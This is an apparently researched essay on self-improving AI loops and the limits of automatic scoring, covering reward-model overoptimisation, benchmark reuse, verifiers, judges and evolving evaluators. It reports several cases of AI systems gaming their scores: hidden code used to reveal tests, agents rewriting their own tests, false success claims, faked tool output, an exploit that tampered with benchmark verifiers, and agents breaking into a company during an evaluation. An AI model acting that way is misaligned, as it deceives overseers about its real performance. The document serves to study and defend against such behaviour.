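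In the general theorem, optimising any fixed score that leaves out a good eventually drives value to people below any given level if the optimisation continues without limit. This holds whichever goods the score includes and whatever the method of optimisation. The theorem requires that value increases with every good and that the goods compete for a limited resource. It also requires that pushing the world too far in any direction leads to something impossible or undesirable, as it does when each good has diminishing returns, and that at least one omitted good can fall very low. When the omitted goods cannot fall so far, as in the example, the loss is limited.

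Economists have a similar result about pay. In Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's 1991 multitask model, an employee divides effort among several tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them. Putting more effort into one task makes it harder for the employee to put effort into the others. A bonus for the measurable tasks therefore draws effort away from the rest, as when teachers paid by test results neglect what the tests don't cover. If the unmeasured work is important and the employee would do a fair amount of it without a bonus, the employer may do best to pay a flat wage.

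An outer loop can't use the equivalent of a flat wage, because it makes no progress without selection. In AIDE² every agent has the same dollar budget, so a version that spends all of it on raising the score beats one that spends a tenth of it making the code readable. How serious this is depends on how much the scored and unscored goals compete. A more capable programmer may write code that is both more correct and easier to read, and selection on correctness will then improve both until the easy gains run out.

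### What happened when researchers measured it

The classic measurements come from chatbots. Developers ask people to choose between pairs of answers and train a reward model to predict their choices. They then select answers that the reward model scores highly, or train the chatbot to produce them. The score stands in for people's actual preferences, which are the target. Measuring those preferences at every stage would take an enormous number of human judgements, so Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a model.

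Their "gold" reward model, with 6 billion parameters, defined the target and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then selected more and more strongly on a smaller model's score and tracked the gold score of the results. They did this either by taking the highest-scoring of n answers (*best-of-n* selection) or by training the chatbot with reinforcement learning.

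To measure how far each method had moved the answers away from those of the original chatbot, they used the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they separate. For best-of-n it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the improvement R in the gold score followed two simple curves:

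- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to zero improvement at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve falls back to zero at about 2.7 times its peak distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve after looking at results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000, which is stronger evidence than a good fit to data they had already seen.

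The normal model explains why the gold score rises but not why it later falls. For large n, zₙ rises roughly in step with d, so the model predicts that the gold score rises almost linearly with d. Regressional noise makes the line less steep but cannot make the gold score fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the extremal type, as selection reaches answers unlike any that the reward model was trained on. Their explanation fits the finding that larger reward models had a smaller β, but the experiment did not isolate the cause.

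Reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A larger chatbot gained less from selection than a smaller one, and its gold score peaked at about the same distance. The gold model belongs to the same family as the models it judged and only approximates human preferences, so the curves leave out any difference between its score and what people want. The chatbots of 2022 were also too weak to manipulate the score deliberately, so Gao and colleagues advise caution about extending the curves to more capable systems.

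#### What later work confirmed and changed

The rise and fall occurs across several methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, when GPT-4's judgements serve as the target. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that the pattern is unavoidable for a broad class of methods that select among finished answers, including best-of-n.

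However, the size of the fall depends on the selection rule. The 2025 work reduces it by hedging, or placing less trust in very high scores. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) goes further, with a pessimistic rule whose results keep improving as n grows in tests where ordinary best-of-n improves and then declines. The 2022 curves therefore show what happens when a developer takes the score at face value, and more careful use of the same score can preserve more of the gain.

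Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much more. They derive a ceiling on the true gain from M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K:

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

σ is the spread of true quality among possible answers, and p is the share of those answers that are relevant to a given question. The derivation assumes that the qualities are independent draws from a normal distribution and that nobody chose the comparisons with knowledge of the qualities. More search raises K but not M, which grows only with more judgements about the target. Once K exceeds roughly ln(pM), further search cannot raise the ceiling, however the developer uses the data.

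Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to supply between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M) to reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For each reward model, they recorded the highest true gain that any amount of selection achieved. These peaks rose in line with √(log M), which explained 99% of the variation for the smallest model. For that model log M fitted almost as well, and √(log M) was clearly better only for the larger ones. Returns diminish steeply with either fit. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%.

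Aouad and colleagues conclude that optimising against a reward model resembles choosing among normal draws with noisy feedback, the situation described by the formula at the start of this section. They have not yet tested this with human preferences or by training a chatbot, since their experiments only selected and reweighted finished answers. For an outer loop, the closest equivalent of a comparison is a reliable verdict on the target, such as a maintainer's decision about a patch. If the result carries over, a developer who multiplies the number of candidates without collecting more verdicts will soon stop making real progress.

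### Using the same test again and again

A benchmark also has a limited number of tasks, and an outer loop uses them repeatedly. If an assistant solves half the tasks in a 500-task test, the standard error of its score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500), or about 2.2 percentage points. If 100 equally good versions are tested and their errors are independent, the highest-scoring one will on average score about 2.5 standard errors, or 5.6 points, above its true level.

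More often the versions differ slightly. If their true scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, the winner will appear to be 6.1 points above average but will really be only 1.0 point above. Using ten times as many tasks would roughly double the real gain. In practice the errors are also correlated, since versions of one assistant succeed and fail on many of the same tasks. If the correlation between the errors of any two equally good versions is 0.75, the illusory lead of 5.6 points shrinks to 2.8, which is still larger than many of the improvements a loop is meant to detect.

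A statistician can correct for 100 comparisons planned in advance. An outer loop cannot plan them, because each proposal depends on earlier results, and through those results the search gradually adapts to the particular 500 tasks. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, propose a *reusable holdout* for this situation. The developer has a training set, open to any analysis, and a holdout set, which only a small program can read. To check a result, the program compares its average on the two sets:

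- If the averages are close, the program confirms this and reveals nothing else.
- If they differ by more than a threshold, the result has overfitted the training set, and the program returns a figure blurred with random noise.

Each answer reveals so little about the holdout tasks that the search can hardly adapt to them. The method relies on *differential privacy*, a technique for publishing statistics about a group without exposing any one member. The number of checks it can support grows exponentially with the holdout's size, as long as the number of overfitted results grows no faster than the square of that size. These are only growth rates, so a 500-task holdout can't necessarily handle 250,000 overfitted results.

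The reusable holdout lets a long search continue without a new test for every round, but its answers are less precise. It also assumes that the training and holdout tasks are independent samples from the same source. If that source differs from customers' work, the holdout will accurately confirm improvements that customers do not want. HarnessOpt-Bench uses a cruder version of the reusable holdout's protection, limiting the information its optimiser gets about the validation and test tasks.

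*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) sets out what a developer would need to do before treating a successor's higher score as evidence of real improvement. The developer must limit the total risk of a wrong choice over the whole run, taking account of everything the loop has already tried, and test the old and new versions side by side on fresh tasks. The developer must also allow a margin for the difference between the test and real use, and justify that margin with separate evidence. AIDE² met part of this standard by averaging repeated runs and using outside benchmarks at the end, but it used the same private data to choose among 99 rewrites.

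### Stopping early and changing the score

Selection on an imperfect score can still produce real improvement. Most of the negative theorems concern the limit of ever stronger selection, and a real loop stops long before that. In the normal model, picking the best of ten candidates gives nearly half the gain of picking the best of a thousand. With the buggy scorer, the best of 100 kept about 90% of the possible gain. The recommendation site improved from 16 to 20 before it declined, and both of Gao and colleagues' curves rise at first.

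Stopping near the peak would preserve these gains, but the score keeps rising after the peak, so the developer also needs some measure of the target itself. For example, maintainers could review 100 patches from every tenth version, and the developer could stop when fewer of them are acceptable. With an acceptance rate around 50%, that sample has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so it would reveal a collapse quickly but take longer to reveal a slow decline.

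Another common precaution is to penalise the KL divergence between the new system and the old one, to keep them close. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this had the same effect as stopping training early and did not improve the gold score at a given distance. Kwa and colleagues prove that the penalty can fail completely when the score has a heavy tail. A chatbot can behave exactly as before almost all the time but very rarely produce an answer with an enormous score, which can make its average score arbitrarily high while its KL divergence stays close to zero. The proof does not assume that the error is independent of the true value, but it shows only that such behaviour is possible, not that training will lead to it.

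Changing the score during the search is more promising. Gao and colleagues calculate what would happen if developers collected fresh preferences and trained a new reward model at regular intervals. If α and β stay the same and the distances from each round add up, k rounds covering a total distance d give

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The extra gain over a single round is βd log k. It counteracts the decline but does not recover the gain lost to ordinary noise, a loss already included in α. Taken literally, the equation implies that ten rounds could reach ten times the best gain from one. That prediction depends heavily on the constants staying the same. Gao and colleagues did not test the formula, and they expect it to break down when the rounds become too short.

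Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a similar result for omitted goods. At regular intervals, a person replaces the score with one that covers the goods that matter most then, given the resources an extra unit of each would take. On the recommendation site, these are revenue and engagement at the start, when the site has 1 unit of each, so the designers' original score is right at first. It stops being right when all four goods reach 5 units, because an extra unit of any of them is then worth the same.

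This guarantee also has conditions. The system must not destroy one good without putting the freed resources into the goods it is scoring. Without that condition, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch the system off immediately. The system must also change things slowly enough for the person to update the score in time, and the person must be able to see how much of each good remains. The developer of the coding assistant can add readability to the score once it becomes scarce, but only if someone has been reading the code. The person may not notice a shortage of the goods that are hardest to measure until long after the score should have changed.

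## Scoring work that has no answer key

No test measures how readable code is, so someone has to read it. Much of the coding assistant's other work has the same problem. A test suite can check a patch, but no comparable test can show whether the assistant's explanation helped the maintainer or whether the bug was worth fixing. To run a loop on such work, the developer needs a substitute for human judgement. Chen and colleagues rank the substitutes from most to least reliable: formal proof, execution feedback, learned judges and the model's own confidence. The less reliable substitutes can be used on more kinds of work.

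### The ladder of verifiers

A proof checker accepts a result only if every step follows from fixed rules, so a loop can run against one indefinitely without accepting a false theorem. The main difficulty comes earlier, when someone has to state the goal in a formal language. The checker guarantees only that the result satisfies that statement. If the statement requires only that a sorting program return its output in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list will pass.

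Execution feedback comes from running the work, for example through a compiler, a test suite or a benchmark. It takes computing time and the labour of writing tests, and it misses failures on inputs that nobody thought to test. It also fails if the agent can access the testing machinery. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes an exploit that solved no tasks but scored 100% on three agent benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified. The official verifiers ran their tests in an environment that the agent or its patch could modify, and accepted whatever results came out.

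A learned judge is a model that reads the work and scores it. It can grade almost any written work for the price of a model call, and an influential early study found that such judges agreed with people about 80% of the time. They also tend to favour long answers, answers shown in a particular position and answers like their own. A judge cannot reliably reward quality that it cannot recognise, and a loop that selects work by the judge's scores will find work that the judge overrates, as in the overoptimisation curves of the previous section.

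The model's own confidence is the easiest signal to obtain and the least reliable. Training on it reinforces the mistakes the model is most confident about. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked models to rate their own answers out of ten, and every model's most common rating was ten. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which models from three providers criticised and rewrote their own work for ten rounds. The amount of new information in each rewrite fell by 55% over those rounds, as the models increasingly just reworded what they had. A single outside check in the third round led them to add new information again.

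Chen and colleagues also observe that the most convincing self-improvement has come from the top two levels, which include FunSearch and AlphaEvolve. They present this as a pattern in the literature, not a measured law. The tasks may explain part of the pattern, since work that a program can check also tends to have a clearer goal.

### Turning judgement into a checklist

Teachers who mark essays often use a marking scheme, and a *rubric* does the same job for a learned judge. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model read a reference answer to each question and write between 7 and 20 criteria that a good response should meet. In the simplest version, a judge marks each criterion c as 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not. Each criterion also has a weight w, and the score is the weighted share that the response meets:

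r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

RLVR is the special case with a single criterion, whether the answer is correct.

Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and avoiding a known pitfall 0.9. Suppose the coding assistant writes a guide to upgrading a program, and the rubric has one criterion of each type. If the guide omits a warning that the rubric marks as essential but meets the other three criteria, it scores 1.9 / 2.9, or 0.66, even though it may be useless. The researchers found fixed weights brittle, and got better results overall by showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single mark out of ten.

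Researchers tested several training signals on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with marking criteria written by physicians. They trained a small model with 7 billion parameters and kept 1,000 of the conversations for testing.

| Training signal | Score on held-out conversations |
|---|---|
| Mark out of ten | 23.9% |
| Mark out of ten, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
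| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

Showing the judge a reference answer gave nearly two-thirds of the best rubric's gain over a plain score. A rubric therefore makes better use of expert knowledge, but somebody still has to supply it. A fixed list of general criteria, such as concision and correctness, did worse than rubrics written for each question.

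In a larger run with about 20,000 medical questions, training with rubrics improved the HealthBench score by up to 31% relative to training with the plain mark. The same model acted as judge in training and in testing, so some of that gain may come from a better fit to that judge. The relative gain was 7% on a multiple-choice science test, where this is less of a concern.

Later work also uses rubrics where an answer key exists. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes systems that check closed questions by program and open-ended ones by rubric, and reports that combining the two works better than using either alone. Other rubrics mark down faulty steps in mathematical working, which basic RLVR does not check. Checking steps takes more work than checking answers, but Chen and colleagues argue that it is worthwhile over time because a corrected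 procedure is useful on every later problem of the same type.

### The generation–verification gap

A model that writes the answers, the rubric and the verdicts is training itself. Song and colleagues define a quantity that limits how much it can learn this way.

Let J(f) be the average true quality of the answers that model f gives. A verifier g, which may be the same model, scores each answer, and the developer gives high-scoring answers more weight. If f(y | x) is the probability of answer y to question x, and w(y) is the weight that follows from g's score, the filtered distribution is

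f_g(y | x) ∝ f(y | x) · w(y)

The *generation–verification gap* is the improvement that this filtering produces:

gap(f, g) = J(f_g) − J(f)

The developer then trains a new model f′ to imitate the filtered answers. If the imitation is accurate to within ε, so that J(f′) differs from J(f_g) by at most ε, then

gap(f, g) − ε ≤ J(f′) − J(f) ≤ gap(f, g) + ε

One round of training can therefore improve the model by the gap and little more, unless something other than the filtering helps.

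Suppose a model answers 40% of questions correctly and, when checking its own answers, accepts 80% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. It keeps 32 correct answers and 18 wrong ones out of every 100, so 64% of the filtered answers are correct. The gap between filtered and unfiltered accuracy is 24 percentage points. If the model accepted correct and wrong answers equally often, the gap would be zero however many answers it wrote.

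A second round would raise accuracy from 64% to about 83% if the acceptance rates stayed the same. In practice the verifier gets worse at telling the remaining answers apart, because the mistakes that survive are the ones it accepts. When Song and colleagues ran the loop on school maths problems with models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, and larger models did not improve for longer. The answers also became less varied, and the models became less likely to produce at least one correct answer in many attempts at a question. Song and colleagues suggest that the models failed to recognise rare correct answers and settled on common wrong ones.

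In the first round, the two smaller models did improve by more than the gap, because training also taught them the benchmark's required answer format. Learning the format raised their scores without improving their reasoning, but an ordinary before-and-after comparison would have counted it as self-improvement.

On trivia questions the gap was below one percentage point at every size tested, presumably because a model that doesn't know a fact can't recognise it either. Sudoku is Wei's example of a problem that is much easier to check than to solve, yet of four Qwen-2 models, only the largest improved on small 4×4 puzzles, with a gap of 17 points on an initial accuracy of 9%. The others could not check even these puzzles reliably. These models are old, and current ones could probably do it. But the result shows that a model can't teach itself a task it verifies badly, even if the task is easy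 to verify in principle.

### Debate and critique

The verifier g can also be a different model. Song and colleagues tried many pairings and found that the gap grew with the size of the verifier and shrank with the size of the model it checked, since larger models' mistakes were harder to spot. A weaker verifier sometimes produced no gap. This matters for an outer loop because each successor may be more capable than the verifier.

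*Debate*, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, is meant to make the weaker judge's task easier. Two models argue for opposite answers, and each looks for the weakest step in the other's argument. The judge only has to decide the point on which they disagree. In *critique*, a model lists faults in a piece of work and the judge checks each one. For example, a maintainer who cannot review a 2,000-line patch can still run the one input that a critic claims will crash it.

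Both methods assume that a fault is easier to demonstrate than to find. This is plausible for a crash but less so for an explanation that is slightly misleading throughout. The evidence on critique is mixed even when the critic is as capable as the writer. Chen and colleagues cite a study of literary translation with nine language models, where repeated refinement mostly improved fluency, style and terminology, while faithfulness to the original improved by a smaller amount and less consistently. They conclude that critique works best when it comes from an external checker, such as a solver that identifies the exact step where a plan fails.

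### Writing verifiers for tasks that have none

A company that collects tasks from real use usually gets them without a verifier. It could ask a coding agent to write one, but Zhang and colleagues, a group mostly from ByteDance, explain why this is harder than ordinary programming. The agent has to write the verifier before anyone has attempted the task, so it has no attempts to test the verifier on. It may rely on files that the verifier won't have access to when it runs. Task descriptions also leave out some requirements, such as a company policy that an agent must get the customer's confirmation before issuing a refund.

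Veritas gives a standard coding agent a list of the evidence that the verifier will receive, a searchable library of 19,603 professional rules, and nine principles for writing checks, such as judging the outcome instead of the method. If a conversation and a database disagree, the verifier relies on the database, because an agent can write that it has cancelled a booking without cancelling it.

To evaluate the results, Zhang and colleagues compared the generated verifiers' verdicts with those of the benchmarks' own verifiers, after removing tasks where the official verdict was itself unreliable. They measured agreement with Cohen's κ:

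κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of verdicts that agree and pₑ is the share that would agree by chance, so κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. A missing verdict counted as wrong. With the same language model throughout, Veritas scored 0.79 on customer-service tasks and 0.72 on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 0.73 and 0.69 for the best of seven standard agents.

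The researchers had used those two benchmarks while designing Veritas. On two sets of command-line tasks they had not used, Veritas scored 0.47 and 0.55. It still beat the standard agents, but it was much further from the official verdicts than on the first two benchmarks. With a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's agent beat Veritas on all three execution-scored benchmarks where Zhang and colleagues could compare them.

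Most of the mistakes were rejections of correct work. On one set of command-line tasks, the verifiers that Veritas wrote accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. Random rejections would slow an outer loop but still let it move in the right direction, whereas if the verifier rejects whatever differs from the solution it was designed around, the loop will favour systems that produce that solution. Zhang and colleagues have not yet tested their verifiers inside a self-improvement loop.

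### Agents that write their own tests

In Veritas, the verifier's writer does not see the work it will judge. A self-improving agent often writes both its program and the tests that score it, and it can change both each round. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured how far such an agent's own score differs from its real performance.

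The researchers asked seven language models to write programs that play five Atari games. In each of ten rounds, the model could rewrite both the program and the tests that scored it. The researchers also ran each program under conditions hidden from the model, in which the game sometimes repeated the previous move. The result was the deployment score, and they gave the model no information about it.

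In all 35 combinations of model and game, the final program scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on its own tests, but in 15 of them it scored worse than random play in deployment. GPT-5.5's programs got perfect scores on their own tests in all five games, yet its Pong program lost every point in deployment. Some models never found a good strategy, while others found one and then overwrote it. In the latter case, the tests changed along with the program, so the self-score stayed high.

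Requiring the models to make their tests stricter did not solve the problem. On Breakout, four of the six models in the main comparison ended up with worse programs under this rule than with no protection. A model can add many demanding tests that still check the wrong conditions.

Guo and colleagues improved results with a small hidden audit called SEAL, which runs the old and new programs under fixed conditions and rejects the new one if its score is clearly lower. The model receives only the decision to accept or reject the change. On Breakout, SEAL raised the average deployment score for all six models, including from 7.9 to 30.0 for Gemini 3 Flash and from 7.4 to 15.2 for GPT-5.5. When the researchers showed the models the audit's scores, results were worse for five of the six and the same for the other.

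These averages come from three runs each, and some of the runs varied enormously. A comparison with an equal number of proposals also suggests that much of the benefit comes from being able to keep an older program. Across four models, the average deployment score was 7.7 without protection, 13.9 when the loop used the agent's own tests and could restore the previous version, and 15.4 with SEAL.

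Guo and colleagues also show why better self-testing may not be enough. Take any rule that accepts or rejects changes using only what the agent can see. Let α be the chance that it rejects a harmless change and β the chance that it accepts a harmful one. Then

α + β ≥ 1 − TV

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability of any observation between harmless and harmful changes. If TV is 0.1, the two kinds of change look almost the same to the agent, and the error rates add up to at least 0.9, compared with 1 for tossing a coin. An outside audit helps only if it reveals a relevant difference, and SEAL's audit did not always do so. In one run, SEAL accepted a program whose audit score had risen from 12.7 to 14.2 while its deployment score fell from 17.6 to 13.8.

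### When the judge cannot see the result

A developer might try replacing the self-written tests with a strong, independent judge. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, tested this with an agent that edited a website to get more people to sign up. Simulated users visited each version, and their sign-ups depended on features such as page size and the number of steps. The agent could not access the simulator.

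The researchers compared three ways of deciding whether to keep a change. The agent could decide for itself, a stronger model could judge the change from the full text of the site, or the loop could keep only changes that increased sign-ups. They ran each method three times, with six changes per run. In a second task, success meant meeting five written requirements, such as having an email field, and any judge could check these by reading the site.

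| Who decides | Accepted changes that did not help: hidden sign-ups | Accepted changes that did not help: visible requirements | Final sign-ups (33 at the start) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | 56% | 50% | 77 |
| A stronger model | 44% | 0% | 87 |
| The measured result | 0% | 0% | 113 |

On the sign-up task, the agent labelled all 54 of its changes as improvements, though more than half did not help. The stronger judge was more critical, but it accepted 40% of the changes that didn't help and rejected 38% of those that did. Once the judge had access to the success criteria, it made no mistakes. The agent's own verdict was still unreliable because the agent never checked its work against the requirements. The zeros in the last row are true by definition, since that loop accepted only measured improvements.

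Park and Choi conclude that the judge was limited mainly by the information it had. Debate would face the same limit, since neither side could point to evidence that wasn't on the page. However, their experiment is a small pilot, and its users followed an invented formula. A judge that knows how real customers behave might do better on a real website.

The measured result was also an imperfect score. When the agent removed the step that verified new users' email addresses, sign-ups rose and the loop kept the change. The stronger model had rejected a similar change because it would add unverified sign-ups, and a business owner might well agree with that decision.

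### Evaluators that improve with the agents

After their search against a fixed evaluation stalled, Iacob and colleagues, a group led from the University of Cambridge, built the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which breeds evaluators alongside the agents they judge. An evaluator that changed freely would make "improvement" meaningless, so the system restricts when and how it can change:

1. The current evaluator stays fixed for a period while the agents compete under it.
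2. At a checkpoint, new evaluators compete with the current one on an *anchor*, a fixed set of held-out examples with known answers. A challenger replaces it only if a cautious estimate of the challenger's accuracy is higher.
3. After a replacement, the system deletes every score that the old evaluator gave and tests agents again.

Checkpoints become less frequent as the run continues, because retesting after every evaluation would make the total amount of testing grow with the square of the length of the search.

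The largest gains came in writing scientific papers. Iacob and colleagues had four automated reviewers judge papers from the evolved writers. On average, the reviewers accepted 21.8% of papers from the best writer evolved under a fixed evaluator and 38.8% from one evolved under changing evaluators on a similar budget. Five times as much searching raised the 38.8% only to 40.5%. The reviewers disagreed widely, accepting 2%, 29%, 43% and 81% of papers from the writer that averaged 38.8%. The result shows that the papers satisfied more automated reviewers, but it is weaker evidence of their scientific value.

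The improvement on mathematical proofs was small. The best evolved system had a higher average mark than a hand-built one, 4.33 against 4.07 out of 7, but produced fewer fully correct proofs. On coding tasks, adding an evolving reviewer to the test suite led to a higher pass rate than the best earlier method, which used 1.35 to 1.72 times as many tokens (the units of text that a language model processes).

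The system can also correct a known bias. Its reviewers had accepted AI-written papers up to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones. At each checkpoint, Iacob and colleagues collected the AI-written papers that the old reviewer had accepted and rewarded the next reviewer for rejecting them. The anchor stopped the new reviewer from rejecting everything. But, as Iacob and colleagues acknowledge, the anchor also limits what the evaluators can learn about quality, because its examples contain only judgements that someone has already made.

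### Finding solutions faster or accepting new ones

A new evaluator changes which papers can pass. Lu separates this from finding acceptable papers more quickly, and demonstrates both kinds of progress with small programs built from AND, OR and XOR gates. A repair agent changes the gates until the program gives the required output for every input. The agent may edit only certain gates, and the verifier rejects any other change.

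With eight inputs and every gate editable, the agent can build 2,187 different functions. Trying candidates blindly takes 1,094 calls to the verifier on average. If each rejection comes with an input on which the candidate failed, the agent can skip all other candidates that fail on that input, and the average drops to about 10. Either way, the agent can solve the same 2,187 tasks.

If the agent may edit only the bottom row of gates, it can build just 81 functions. For example, it can't build a four-input program that outputs 1 when the first two inputs are both 1 or the last two are both 1, because that needs an OR gate at the top and the top gate is fixed as AND. No search strategy will find that program until someone changes which gates the agent may edit.

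Similarly, the coding assistant's benchmark score may rise because it wastes fewer attempts, while the verifier still accepts the same range of work. A loop can make a lot of progress through faster search, but if the tests accept only one way of fixing a bug, more search won't get a better fix accepted.

Repeating a check doesn't widen what the verifier can accept. Lu proves that if a randomised check is wrong at most a third of the time, the majority of N independent repetitions is wrong with probability at most e^(−N/18), or about 0.4% for 101 repetitions. This guarantee doesn't apply to repeated calls to one learned judge, because the calls share the judge's blind spots and so aren't independent.

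### Models that act on the score itself

Most of the errors so far have come from verifiers that missed something, but capable models can also distort a score by reward hacking. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The *time horizon* is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes in half of its attempts.

The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent program. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another it extracted concealed source code that described the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted such attempts:

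| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The first follows METR's usual method, but a model that cheats on a task may also have been able to solve it honestly. An outer loop that used only the final score would have taken the figure in the last row, which is more than twenty times the first. METR also notes that prompts and the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate is not a fixed property of the model.

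Agents can set out to learn how they are scored. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR later investigated the incident and concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be working out how the scorer operated.

### Defences with evidence behind them

Hidden tests have the most direct support. Guo and colleagues' audit improved results inside a self-improving loop, and in AIDE², private scores kept inflated public scores from deciding selection. Hidden tests may be more important for longer projects. Park and Choi cite SpecBench, a study of coding agents in which the gap between pass rates on visible and hidden tests grew steeply with task length. But hiding a test is not enough if the agent can reach it, as GPT-5.6 Sol did. It is safer to run the test on a separate machine, as HarnessOpt-Bench does, and return only a verdict.

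The case for independent judges depends more on the task. Park and Choi cite EvilGenie, a study in which a language model detected reward hacking in code so well that hidden tests added little. They also cite a study of agents that claimed success when they had failed, in which no combination of five judges and five prompts reliably caught the false claims. Judges can recognise their own model's writing, and those that recognise it better also favour it more. The developer of the coding assistant would therefore do better with a judge from another model family, and should give it access to the running software as well as the assistant's account of it.

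There is less direct evidence for periodic human audits, because none of these experiments compared an audited loop with an unaudited one. People do find faults that automatic scoring misses. The Darwin Gödel Machine's developers discovered its faked tool output by inspecting its logs. According to Zhang and colleagues, 93 software developers screened 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and flagged 61% for tests that could reject valid solutions. The benchmark's creators discarded 68% of the tasks and took the 500 in SWE-bench Verified from the rest. A year later, other researchers found that 26 of those 500 still had tests that accepted wrong patches. A random sample of 50 tasks would have had about a 94% chance of including at least one of the 26, but the original reviewers had already looked at all 500.

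## Which parts of AI research can be scored automatically

For a system that improves itself, AI R&D is the work that most needs a score. In an August 2026 debate, Greenblatt defended his view that much of this work is already easy to check. His opponent, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, doubted that the checkable part would be enough.

### Greenblatt's case and Patel's objections

Greenblatt starts with research tasks small enough to run in a container, a sealed computing environment that developers can copy and reset. An AI system might get eight H100s (high-end graphics chips) and instructions to train the best language model it can at about the size of GPT-2. Other tasks could involve image classifiers or video generators, or ask the system to implement an algorithm from a description. Each attempt gets a numerical score, so developers can use the tasks for reinforcement learning with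 verifiable rewards (RLVR). Greenblatt presumes that AI companies already do some of this and could do much more.

He thinks AI research is in some ways better suited to such training than mathematics. A researcher who wants a model to reach a given loss twice as fast can see when they are halfway there, whereas a mathematician often can't tell whether a proof is nearly finished. He says improvements in machine learning also tend to add up without interfering with each other, so a system can keep one small gain and look for the next.

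The last step in his argument is transfer from these small tasks to frontier research, which he expects to be "pretty good, but not amazing". Developers could improve this transfer with short training runs on larger models and a few experiments at full scale.

Patel's main objection is that automatic scoring misses ideas whose value takes a long time to show. His example is *scaling laws*, formulas that predict how a model's loss falls as developers add computing power, data and parameters. The idea, from 2020, was eventually tested when it helped developers train GPT-4 better. But someone first had to think of looking for such a law and work out which experiments would reveal it, and the benefit appeared only when a company paid for a very large model. A loop that rewards an immediate drop in a small model's loss does not reward that kind of work. Patel sees the same pattern in mathematics,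 where AI systems have found striking counterexamples but have not developed anything like group theory.

Greenblatt replied that machine learning is a shallow field by comparison, and that anyone can learn what a scaling law is in a few minutes. He thinks AI systems are more likely to lack practical judgement about experiments than deep ideas. For example, he believes researchers could have used reinforcement learning to teach GPT-3 to reason step by step, with interesting results in maths, if they had got the details right.

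Patel asked why it took the field so long, given how many people were trying in 2022. Greenblatt blamed bugs and a shortage of computing power, which mattered because large experiments can succeed even when the settings are slightly wrong. This explanation is plausible, but it weakens his case for small tasks. If good ideas failed in small experiments because of poor settings, a loop that scored ideas in small experiments would have rejected them too.

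### A worked example: the nanoGPT speedrun

Patel's example of a containerised task was the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. It grew out of nanoGPT, Karpathy's compact code for training models like GPT-2. Karpathy's autoresearch instead fixes the training time and measures the loss.

Entrants must reach a loss of 3.28 on held-out web text, using eight H100s and a fixed supply of training text. They can change almost everything else, including the model's architecture, the low-level code and the *optimiser*, the rule that adjusts the model's weights after each batch of text. Results vary between runs, so a new record needs enough runs to show that the average loss meets the target.

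Speedrun time is close to an ideal score by Wei's conditions. A run takes minutes, everyone agrees on what counts as better, and a saving of one second is visible. AI agents do well at the speedrun. The survey of automated research experiments in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) includes an automated search over speedrun configurations by the company Prime Intellect, which reports that its agents beat the human baseline.

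The timing covers only the final training run, not the failed experiments that led to a record. It also doesn't reflect how much the finished model costs to use or whether it can do anything besides predict web text. Because the training text is fixed, entrants get no credit for finding better data, which can matter a good deal. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparison in which most older web datasets differed in training efficiency by a factor of up to three.

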